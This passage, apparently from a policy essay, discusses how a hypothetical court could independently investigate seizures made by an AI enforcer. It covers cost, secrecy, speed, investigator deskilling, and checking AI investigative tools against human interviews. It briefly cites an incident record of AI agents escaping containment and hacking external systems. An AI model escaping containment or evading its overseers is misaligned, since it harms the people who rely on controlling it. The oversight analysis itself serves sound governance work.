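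The Commission can therefore test a developer's claims about a model instead of relying on the developer's paperwork. But its task is to enforce developers' duties, and a court reviewing a seizure could not use these powers itself. The Act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

### Cost and secrecy

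A full inquiry into every seizure would be expensive. The NTSB has around 400 staff, and the analysis of the Hugging Face attack alone used about $400,000 in computing credits. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but that money must also fund its other research. Bollinger and colleagues consider lasting funding from outside the AI industry the most useful step towards independent monitoring.

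To reduce the cost, the court could investigate only a random sample of seizures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 seizures are mistaken and the court investigates 50. On average, it will examine one of the mistaken seizures and miss the other 19. The main benefit is that the court could estimate for itself how often the enforcer is wrong, which the judges would otherwise have to learn from the operator. That estimate would be rough at first, since finding one mistake in 50 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to about 11%. To correct more individual mistakes, the court would also have to investigate when a council gives it a good reason.

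Operators will object that outside investigators could leak their secrets, and the concern is legitimate. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes nobody obtained sensitive information. Other investigators have found ways to limit the risk. The IAEA can let a country cover sensitive equipment if the inspectors can still answer their question. The NTSB cannot publish cockpit voice recordings, but it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. The gate court could protect the enforcer's code, like its alarm thresholds, by showing it to the council's advisers in confidence.

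### Speed

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month, but its final report often takes more than a year. Residents who really are captive cannot wait that long for help, and a council that has done nothing wrong should not lose its gates for a year.

METR suggests narrower early investigations that establish the basic facts. The gate court could make a temporary order based on evidence from the first few days, then replace it once its own staff have reported. But the court must preserve evidence immediately. After the Alaska Airlines accident, Congress passed a law requiring airliners to move to voice recorders that keep 25 hours of sound. The court could likewise require the archive to stop all deletions as soon as the enforcer uses force.

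### Investigators who lose their skills

If the enforcer is usually right, people who could investigate it may get little practice. Bollinger and colleagues warn that people review an AI agent's output less critically as it proves useful, and gradually give it decisions they never meant to hand over.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that skills can also decline. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. When working without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed between the two periods.

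Random investigations would keep the court's staff in practice even in years with few disputes. A clerk who has questioned 30 families will probably notice more than a clerk whose first interview takes place during a crisis. The court could also give its staff staged cases whose answers it knows, and have them solve some without AI tools.

### Investigators who need AI tools

A small staff could not read two million items, so the court's investigators would need their own AI tools. Outside monitors already face the same pressure. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, has a summary marked as AI-generated. If the court's tools need a second AI system to check them, and that system needs a third, independent fact-finding may only increase the number of machines the judges must trust.

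The regress can stop when a tool points to something a person can check, such as a clip the clerk can watch. A clip the tool misses is a greater problem, because nobody will know to look for it.

The clerk's interviews can help measure what the tool misses. Suppose 40 residents each tell the clerk when they walked out during the disputed week, and the tool finds 30 of these departures in the footage. The clerk can then watch the footage for the other ten. If eight of them are visible, the tool missed about a fifth of the 38 departures that the cameras recorded, and it may be missing a similar share elsewhere. The last two may not appear because the recording has gaps or the residents were mistaken, and the clerk can ask whoever was with those two residents that evening.
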